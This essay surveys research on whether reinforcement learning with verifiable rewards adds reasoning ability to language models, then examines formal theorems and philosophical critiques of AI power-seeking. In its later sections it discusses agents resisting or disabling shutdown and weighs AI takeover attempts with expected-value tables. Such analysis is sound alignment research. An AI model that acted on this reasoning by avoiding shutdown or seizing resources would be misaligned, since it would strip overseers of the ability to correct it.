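In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether base models could already solve the problems that RLVR seemed to have taught them to solve. They gave base and trained models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For a problem with pass rate p on a single attempt, the expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

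Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 5% of the time. It would score 5% with one attempt per problem and almost 100% with 256. If training then made the model always solve the first problem and never the second, it would score 50% with any number of attempts. Its first-attempt score would rise tenfold, but it could solve only half as many problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. When the team ran the training themselves, first-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share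 solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one valid derivation. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, raised the score however many attempts the model was given. A model can therefore learn new ways of reasoning after pretraining, but the models in these RLVR runs didn't.

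Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied models that already wrote out long reasoning before their reinforcement learning began. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four test sets. There were 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, but just 3.5% of these cases held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

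Chen and colleagues argue that totals like these can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, first-try accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute the losses to further training on problems the model could already solve some of the time, which made its answers less varied.

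They then shifted the training toward problems that the model had rarely or never solved. The resulting model matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four tests. The only large gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. It is also hard to show that the base model could not have solved a problem, because a model with a true pass rate of 1 in 1,000 will still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

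Longer training runs haven't settled the dispute. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that prolonged training enlarged the set of problems a small model could solve. Yang tested a successor to that model, ProRL v2, at the token limit used in its training, and found that its whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers within that limit. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that appeared to have levelled off at 30% accuracy and then reached 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. The same paper reports a test on 29 problems that a base model got wrong and its trained version got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29.

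Studies of what changes inside the model conflict too. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, the opposite of the earlier finding. They still conclude that RLVR only brings out existing knowledge, partly because the model's internal activity distinguished flawed from sound reasoning no better at the end of training than at the beginning. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end.

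*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles the conflicting findings most convincingly. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved results at 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The sceptical studies mostly tested ordinary maths and programming problems, which do not meet the first condition. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) adds that learning hard problems can expand what a model is able to solve while making it forget easier ones, which would explain why overall scores so often show no progress.

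The difference between bringing out an ability and adding one also gets smaller as tasks get longer. As in the earlier example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in about 37% of attempts. A test of single steps would find no new ability, because the base model could already do every step. But the base model would probably not have completed the whole task in 256 attempts, or even in several thousand. Training that only makes a model more reliable can therefore give it abilities that the base model lacked in practice.

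### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to one problem. Training on one particular problem raised a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's score on a standard test of 500 maths problems from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same score.

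Another problem that worked well was to find how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. It can't have taught the model much mathematics, because the base model usually got as far as the last step, the cube root of 2,048, and then gave various roundings of it. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 and only 6.3% were 12.8, which earned the reward even though 12.7 is more accurate. Much of the improvement on some problems came from learning to present answers in the expected format. The team also raised the test score by 27 points without any reward for correctness, by training the model only to make its output more varied.

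Training on one problem can also involve a lot of practice. The model made 1,024 attempts at each step and had fully learned the sail problem before step 100, but its test scores kept improving for well over a thousand steps. After about 1.4 million attempts, its reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

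Training on one problem also improved results in other subjects. A single geometry problem often improved algebra, and the problem behind the 73.6% result raised the model's score on easy school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems instead lowered the score to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) likewise reports that one well-chosen maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. The gains are broad because the model already had broad abilities that it wasn't using well, which suggests the gains can't continue indefinitely.

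### The same problem with sparse and dense rewards

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues directly varied a model's starting pass rate in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026). They used one problem from the 2025 AIME and three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the original, one with extra training on the correct answer, and one trained against it. They then gave each version either a pass-or-fail reward or a dense reward, in which another language model gave partial credit for five steps of the solution.

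| Starting model | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unchanged | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained against the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward greatly improved the unchanged model's performance, and the team presents this as evidence against the view that RLVR can't teach new behaviour. But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@k standard the model already had the ability. The version trained against the answer is the better test of new behaviour. Its partial credit rose, but it never solved the problem. The designers also had to know the solution to write the dense reward.

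The pass-or-fail result is surprising because Wang and colleagues started from a similar pass rate on the sail problem and soon reached nearly 100%. The difference may be due to the kind of mistake, since the sail model only had to change how it rounded a number, while the AIME problem required a complete derivation.

In a simpler task from the same study, models had to produce a particular film quotation. The results of training with a pass-or-fail reward depended heavily on how often a model produced the quotation beforehand. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9%, one that began at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that had never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples still never did.

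### Ord's forecast and the results of 2026

In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord accepts that reinforcement learning had produced big successes in subjects such as olympiad mathematics and software engineering, but points out that laboratories had chosen to train on these subjects. The public discovered abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that even their developers hadn't known about. If, as Ord hypothesises, training now deepens models' abilities in the areas it targets but spills over less to others, such surprises will become much rarer, and progress on targeted tests will be weaker evidence of general progress than it used to be.

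In small experiments, some of the gains from training do carry over to other kinds of task. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) compares training methods that started from the same visual-reasoning model and used the same practice tasks. On kinds of task outside the practice set, the model scored 0.377 after RLVR and 0.328 after supervised training. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning is especially narrow, but it doesn't test Ord's comparison with pretraining on trillions of words.

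The leading models of 2026 provide a larger but less controlled test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

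The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short on more than half the projects, but few people would call an agent that can do the other 41% narrow.

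*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, looks for weak spots instead. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and its designers built them from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text.

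That unevenness roughly fits Ord's forecast, since RLVR has mostly trained models to reason at length in text. But it isn't strong support, because the questions came from a search for failures, and a weakness in vision could just as easily come from pretraining.

The high scores are equally hard to interpret. Laboratories don't publish how much of a gain comes from better pretraining, a wider variety of practice tasks, or the reward. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would show depth in a trained area, as Ord predicted, if the developer had trained its model on thousands of small games, but it would be an impressive case of spillover if the developer had trained it on none. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

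### Speed and breadth

Pretrained models develop quickly under simple rewards in the areas they practise, contrary to the prediction that such rewards make development slow. R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million answers to become excellent at competition mathematics, whereas AlphaZero, starting from nothing, played 140 million games to master Go. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to above 70% in eight months. Ord's estimate of how little information a reward carries could still be correct, because developers can run a great deal of inefficient practice and most of the learning has already happened in pretraining.

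The prediction still holds where the pass rate is close to zero, and it holds better for agents that start from scratch. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small networks to influence a string of binary digits so that the number it spelled would be divisible by k. The networks found out only at the end whether they had succeeded. To do well, they had to keep track of the remainder, and Allchin measured how much information about it their internal activity contained. For k = 2 or 3, they had most of the information found in networks also trained directly to predict the remainder, but for k = 11 they had only about a third.

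The evidence rules out the strong prediction that an agent with a simple reward is good at only one thing. Pretraining gives a model broad abilities, and later training on a narrow subject seems to leave most of them intact. R1-Zero still scored 88.8% on a general-knowledge test covering dozens of subjects. When Clay and colleagues trained a model with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, its score on school maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%, but its general-knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%. By contrast, DeepMind's Atari agents, which had no pretraining, usually got worse at one game when they trained on another.

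Ord's weaker claim, that reinforcement learning improves models less outside the areas it trains than pretraining once did, remains open. Even if the claim is true, developers can train models on more kinds of task. A model could then become broadly capable one area at a time, with a pass-or-fail reward in each.

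## Whether most goals make power worth seeking

A pass-or-fail reward can make a pretrained model highly capable, but any reason for it to seek power has to come from its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals provide such a reason, and later researchers proved theorems about this claim. The theorems make the claim precise enough to check, and whether it holds depends heavily on what "most" means.

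### The argument in words

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers counteract these drives. An agent that plans well will try to secure whatever helps with its goal, unless the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. For example, a robot built to play chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't play once it is off.

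Bostrom listed five useful means, with conditions attached: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner, for instance by coming to value its promises for their own sake. Greater intelligence may also not be worth the resources it uses. The larva of a sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

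A superintelligent agent with mature technology and no rivals has the strongest reason to gather resources without limit. It could launch a single self-copying probe and collect matter from other star systems with little further effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use that matter for defences and for computers to plan with. But Bostrom accepted that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or has equally strong competitors.

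In one of the oldest examples, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine with the very simple goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The machine turned the whole planet into computers to improve its chances. Turner (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, anticipates the reply that no designer would set so narrow an objective. He answers that the example isn't special and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, though the theorems he offers in support prove much less than that.

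### A measure of power

Turner had first published some of these theorems with colleagues. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They consider environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R gives each state a reward, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total that an agent could collect starting from state s. The power of s is

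POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over some range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total over an endless future into an average per step.

If the agent can never leave a state and earns x at every step there, V*(s) is x/(1 − γ), and the power is the average of x over the reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An inescapable state then has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose among n such states will pick the best one, and the largest of n random numbers averages n/(n + 1), so a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, has a power of about n/(n + 1).

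Suppose the agent can either enter the building with 20 junctions or switch off at the entrance, and that it stays forever in whichever end state it reaches.

| Where the agent is | End states it can still reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At the entrance | 1,048,577 | 0.999999 |
| Past 10 junctions | 1,024 | 0.999 |
| Past 19 junctions | 2 | 0.667 |
| In a room | 1 | 0.5 |
| Off | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent in a room has no more power than one that is switched off. Walking through the building uses up the agent's power, which is useful at the entrance only for reaching the right room.

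Empowerment also falls as the agent walks, but someone has to choose how many steps to look ahead. In an example from Turner and colleagues, empowerment keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. Their own measure uses the discount factor instead and settles on a single value.

### What "most" means

A real agent maximises one reward function, but a state's power is averaged over a set of them, so it depends on which ones are in the set. If the set contains only a reward for being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues address this by rearranging which states receive which rewards.

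Take any reward function and list every way of giving the same rewards to different states. They call this list an orbit. If three states have rewards of 5, 1 and 0, the orbit has six members. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its reverse. In symbols, f ≥most g means that for every R,

(number of R′ in R's orbit with f(R′) > g(R′)) ≥ (number with f(R′) < g(R′)).

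One of the two main results, which we can call the options theorem, compares the futures open to an agent. Let F(s) be the set of futures it can bring about from s. Each future is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), after swapping the labels of some states, then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

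Similarly, if the futures after action a contain a copy of those after action a′, and the agent can't reach either set of states any other way, then a is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as a′.

The proof swaps the labels to turn each reward function that favours the smaller set of futures into a different one that favours the larger set. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so those that favour the smaller set can never be in the majority.

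The other main result, the end-state theorem, concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. For them, only the place where they finally settle matters. Let D and D′ be two sets of end states (or of cycles that the agent could repeat forever). If D contains a copy of D′, and no other place where the agent could settle shares a state with either, then

P(D) ≥most P(D′),

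where P(D) is the probability that some optimal policy settles in D. In Pac-Man, for example, moving left at the wrong moment gets the player killed, while the other directions leave thousands of ways for the game to end up. Most rearrangements of any reward make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble Pac-Man's score.

More power isn't always better. Suppose there are three end states, each equally likely to be the best. A short path leads to two of them, and a longer path leads to all three. The longer path offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the short path is optimal for two goals out of three because it reaches their best end state sooner.

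### The off switch in the building

Switching off takes one step, while reaching a room takes about 20 more. The futures inside the building therefore don't contain an exact copy of the future in which the agent is off, so the options theorem doesn't apply. The end-state theorem does apply, with one end state if the agent switches off and 1,048,576 if it doesn't.

If a reward of 1 is placed in a random end state and the agent has a map showing where it is, switching off is best only when the reward is for being off, which is true of 1 goal in 1,048,577. The fraction is the same if every end state has its own random reward, because the off state is no more likely than any room to have the largest reward. Each room is also best for only that fraction of goals. The off state is special because somebody can force the agent into it at the entrance, whereas the agent can walk past a room it has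 no use for.

With N rooms, a random walk finds the reward with probability 1/N, and switching off is best for 1 goal in N + 1. Adding rooms therefore makes the reward harder to find, but it also makes staying on better for a larger share of goals. An agent that rarely receives its reward may still have good reason to resist shutdown once it knows how to reach that reward.

Before the agent has learned the map, it has almost no reason to stay on. Turner and colleagues point out that you could buy a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define power relative to the best policy the agent knows. By that measure, a random walker at the entrance has a power of 1/2, the same as an agent that is off. An agent that knows the way to k rooms, and chooses only among those rooms and the off state, has a power of (k + 1)/(k + 2). If the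 reward is 1 point in an unknown room, one more random walk earns about a millionth of a point on average, while a walk with the map earns the whole point. Slow learning delays the incentive to stay on but doesn't remove it.

Discounting future rewards can remove the incentive to seek power. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a room 20 steps away is worth about 12% of what it would be if the agent could get there immediately. An agent that earned half a point per step for being shut down would prefer that to a room 20 steps away that earned it a full point per step.

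The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because "at least as many" allows ties. If the agent gets a penalty of 1 for ending up in a particular state, instead of a reward of 1, it can avoid a penalised room equally well by switching off or by entering another room. Staying on is strictly better only if the penalty is for being off. Of the 1,048,577 rearrangements of this goal, one favours staying on, none favours switching off and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds, but almost none of these goals give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

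### Which simple rewards?

The theorems apply to simple rewards without further assumptions. Rearranging a reward for reaching one state gives rewards for reaching the others, so in the building the count compares more than a million equally simple goals.

Most environments are less tidy, and in them most rearrangements of a simple reward are not simple. Pac-Man's score goes up when the player eats a dot. A random rearrangement of that reward might follow no rule, rewarding one screen and penalising another that differed by a single dot, and nobody would train an agent on it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so the rewards in use are not random draws from an orbit. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

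Turner later extended the argument to rewards that depend only on a few features of each state. In one example, the left branch of a fork leads only to a triangle, and the right branch leads to a circle and a star. If the reward depends only on shape, at least two thirds of the rearrangements of the rewards favour going right. If every position can have its own reward, the theorems guarantee only that at least half do.

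Rewarding features instead of individual states can also weaken the result. Suppose the building's million rooms have carpets in three colours, and designers can reward only a carpet colour or the off state.

| What the reward can distinguish | Share of goals for which switching off is best |
|---|---|
| Every end state | 1 in 1,048,577 |
| Three carpet colours, or off | 1 in 4 |
| On or off | 1 in 2 |

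The building and the agent's abilities are the same in each row, so the lopsided count came from allowing goals to distinguish between a million rooms.

Weighting goals by simplicity can have the same effect. Suppose a goal's probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. Describing the off state might take one bit, while describing a particular room might take 21 bits, one to specify that it is a room and 20 to specify the route to it. The off state then gets a probability of 1/2, and the million rooms share the other half.

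At the opposite extreme, a goal may depend on the exact sequence of the agent's actions as well as on what it observes. In Turner's analysis, the tendency to avoid shutdown then disappears. The formal model lets an agent keep choosing actions after shutdown, even though they have no effect, so there are as many possible histories after shutdown as after staying on. Goals that favour shutdown can therefore be paired one-to-one with goals that favour staying on.

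The answer therefore depends on which simple goals agents are likely to have. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, defines a convergent strategy as one that suits most goals with a short description, such as making paperclips or diamonds. "Be switched off" is also a short goal, but in practice designers want agents to accomplish things and have almost no reason to give them that one.

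Turner uses the video game StarCraft II to show how a reward's content affects power-seeking. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, and to survive so that it can. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. If all the weights are zero, it learns nothing. These rewards are about equally simple, but designers almost always choose positive weights. The case for power-seeking is therefore stronger for the simple rewards people use than for a random simple reward.

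### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy or observe everything. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results to agents that fall short of the best policy. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as which outcome earns the reward, redirects it towards different outcomes. In the building, the off state can swap rewards with any of 1,048,576 rooms, so for each parameter setting that leads a retargetable agent to switch off, a great many lead it to a room. This holds even if the agent chooses better outcomes only somewhat more often than worse ones, or accepts any outcome above a certain standard.

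Not every learner is retargetable. DQN never learned to reach even the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, so moving the treasure from one distant room to another would probably have made no difference to it. The argument doesn't apply to a learner that can't find its reward, because the reward doesn't influence its behavior. According to Turner's dissertation, the more power an agent could gain, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead it to seek power.

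These results still describe a collection of possible agents. If somebody already knows an agent's goal, they can work out directly whether it should avoid shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) covers the case in between, where the training rewards are known but the learned goal isn't. The paper assumes that the agent has learned a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with those rewards. It then proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when placed in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so.

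Suppose an agent learns to fetch the reward in the building and then finds itself in an annexe with eight unfamiliar rooms and an off switch it has never seen. Its training is consistent with any values for those nine end states. If every ranking of the nine is equally likely, switching off is best with a probability of 1/9. Unlike the original count, this doesn't require designers to choose rewards at random. But it does assume that a learned goal extends to new situations more or less at random, whereas a network might treat all unfamiliar rooms alike. (Turner has since called it a misconception to treat a reward function as the goal of the agent trained on it, which is a problem for all of these results.)

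### Useful, pursued, catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power. The third and strongest, which the argument for catastrophe depends on, is that agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

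Even an agent with only one goal may not seek power that would be useful to it. Suppose somebody presses the off switch before 1 walk in 100. For an agent that knows the way, disabling the switch would raise the average reward per walk from 0.99 to 1. If disabling it carries a penalty of 0.02 points, it isn't worthwhile for a single walk, even though staying on is useful for all but one of the 1,048,577 goals. The theorems concern how many goals power would serve, but an agent's choice also depends on how much it would gain. An agent that expected to make 1,000 walks would gain about 10 points by disabling the switch once, far more than the 0.02-point penalty.

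Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the claim that agents will avoid shutdown, rather than the claim that they will seek power in harmful ways. Avoiding shutdown is most worrying if an agent already wants something harmful. Having more power, in Turner's sense, can just mean being in a better position to achieve a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Avoiding shutdown is more dangerous than Thorstad's objection suggests, though, because people would correct a mistake in an agent's goal by switching it off.

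### Dreamland

In his sharpest objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with a large region he calls Dreamland. An agent there can move between states but can never leave or affect the outside world. In each state, it might count a different sheep.

If we give Dreamland 2,097,152 states, twice the number of rooms in the building, and again place a reward of 1 in a random end state, Dreamland contains the reward for two goals out of three. By the end-state theorem, most goals then favour entering Dreamland and staying there, even though an agent in Dreamland is as harmless as one that is off.

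Defenders of the theorem then face a dilemma. If they accept the new count, designers could easily fix power-seeking by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep as much the same, they can no longer argue from the number of states, because the agent might see the million rooms as much the same too.

The best reply is that people give agents goals about documents, profits or rooms, not about counting particular sheep. Entering Dreamland helps with none of these, however many states it has. If the reward is always in a room, entering Dreamland is best for none of the 1,048,576 goals. This reply supports the conclusion, but it relies on a premise about which goals agents are likely to have, and someone who accepts that premise hardly needs the theorem.

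The same problem affects the rearrangements themselves. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. Thorstad compares this to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Being able to blackmail or murder her as well gives the person more bad options, but hardly makes a crime more likely.

The comparison assumes that training shapes an agent's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's. As evidence, Thorstad reports telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Turner answers this kind of point in his dissertation by distinguishing knowing what people want from being motivated to do it. A refusal in conversation is better evidence of the knowledge than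 of the motivation. Only experiments on trained agents can show which values they act on.

### Different goals, different means

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also starts by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one, because they would have to give up more than they are willing to. Defenders of the view that most goals make power worth seeking sometimes reply that a superintelligence would have to sacrifice little to get resources. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can know how much an agent would be sacrificing without knowing its goals. An agent whose only aim is to compute digits of pi might not want to spend any time away from its calculations.

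Gallow then gives an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, random desires. Each complete way the world could go, including what Sia does, gets its own random value. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize power.

That is compatible with the count in the building. Sia is as likely to prefer switching off to going to room 5 as the reverse, but walking in has an advantage because it leaves a million rooms to choose from later. Gallow finds this advantage in a game where Sia is offered a different prize each day and must take it or wait. Other things being equal, she will probably wait, because she is comparing one prize with the best of all the later ones.

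However, a preference for having more choices later can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. In a game of up to ten rounds, she could take the safe option in any one round or never take it. Ten of those eleven plans begin with pulling the trigger, so Gallow's bias can favour risking death.

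He finds two other biases. The first is that Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, because averaging over many random values usually gives a middling result, while a single outcome is more often the best or the worst. In an example with three acts, this makes the most predictable one about 38% likely to be chosen and the least predictable about 29%. It is hard to tell whether this bias would push an agent toward or away from a takeover, since people's responses would be hard to predict.

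Sia also tends to keep her desires unchanged. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits her to one prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two random values instead of a single one, so if the values are identically distributed, she keeps her desires two times out of three. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

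Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own intelligence or hoarding resources would delay the delivery. This is a good objection to Bostrom's list as a whole, but a weaker one to including survival on it, since an agent that is switched off before it delivers the milk will fail. The objection also depends on the goal being small and urgent. An agent with the goal of supplying milk for the next century would have time to hoard resources.

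Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. One possibility is that an action promotes a goal by making success more probable, but whether it does so depends on what the action is compared with. Buying a steel mill would help a paperclip maker compared with doing nothing, but might hurt it compared with running the factory it already has.

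### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney defends more of the thesis than Gallow or Thorstad does. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. It is certain to choose that option if the extra range lets it do better whatever its goal is. Survival usually meets at least the weaker condition, since a running agent can get much the same result as a switched-off one by doing nothing. Free information does too, because the agent can ignore it.

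Most real choices are less clear-cut, because they open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two abilities. A veto would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
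|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which ability is more useful depends on the goal. Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. To predict some choices, an observer has to know something about the agent's goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better than that, whatever it wanted, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to how agents will behave when they have a good chance of gaining such power. It would be a poor guide in a world like the present one, where even the strongest individuals have rivals and seeking power is risky and can rule out things like a quiet private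 life.

That explains why the count in the building is so one-sided. An agent with a map can reach any end state with certainty, so it has absolute power over where it ends up, and shutdown would take all of that power away. An agent that runs a company has to bargain with customers, suppliers and regulators, and it may lose in one direction much of what it gains in another. For such an agent, counting the goals that power would serve is a poor substitute for knowing what the agent wants and what it could realistically take.

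One agent can have absolute power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues give a formal account of when an agent that seeks power will also take it from others.

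## Limited goals and omitted values

An agent with a small enough goal may have little use for power. According to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, people who expect AI to be hard to align often argue that useful goals of this kind are difficult to find. One possible example is making exactly 10 million paperclips a year. The harm such a goal could do depends on where it stops and what it leaves out.

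### Ten million paperclips a year

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more steel. Suppose its factory will make 100 million paperclips over ten years, and seizing the world's resources would let it make 10¹⁵. Attempting a takeover would produce more paperclips on average, even if only one attempt in a million succeeded. An agent that wants exactly 10 million a year has no use for the extra steel, because the factory already makes that many.

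Bostrom argued that a limited goal can still give an agent a use for power. According to a discussion of his 2014 book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a sensible agent is never completely certain that it has met its target, because its evidence could be misleading. It might therefore keep checking its count and build ever larger computers to look for obscure ways it could have failed.

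*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, uses a cartoon to make the same point. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, adding another bucket can raise the probability slightly, because there might be a leak. Capping the score at 1 therefore doesn't limit how much effort the broom puts into filling the cauldron.

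The reply is that extreme checking carries its own risks. Suppose an agent wants to hit its target in each of the next ten years and miscounts in one year out of a million. If it successfully seized the world's resources for a recount, it would prevent miscounts and stop anyone from switching it off. But people would resist the takeover, and if they won, the agent would miss all ten targets.

| Yearly chance that people switch it off | Chance that a takeover fails | Average targets met without a takeover | Average targets met with a takeover attempt |
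|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.99999 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 9.99999 | 9.999999 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.47 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.47 | 9.9 |

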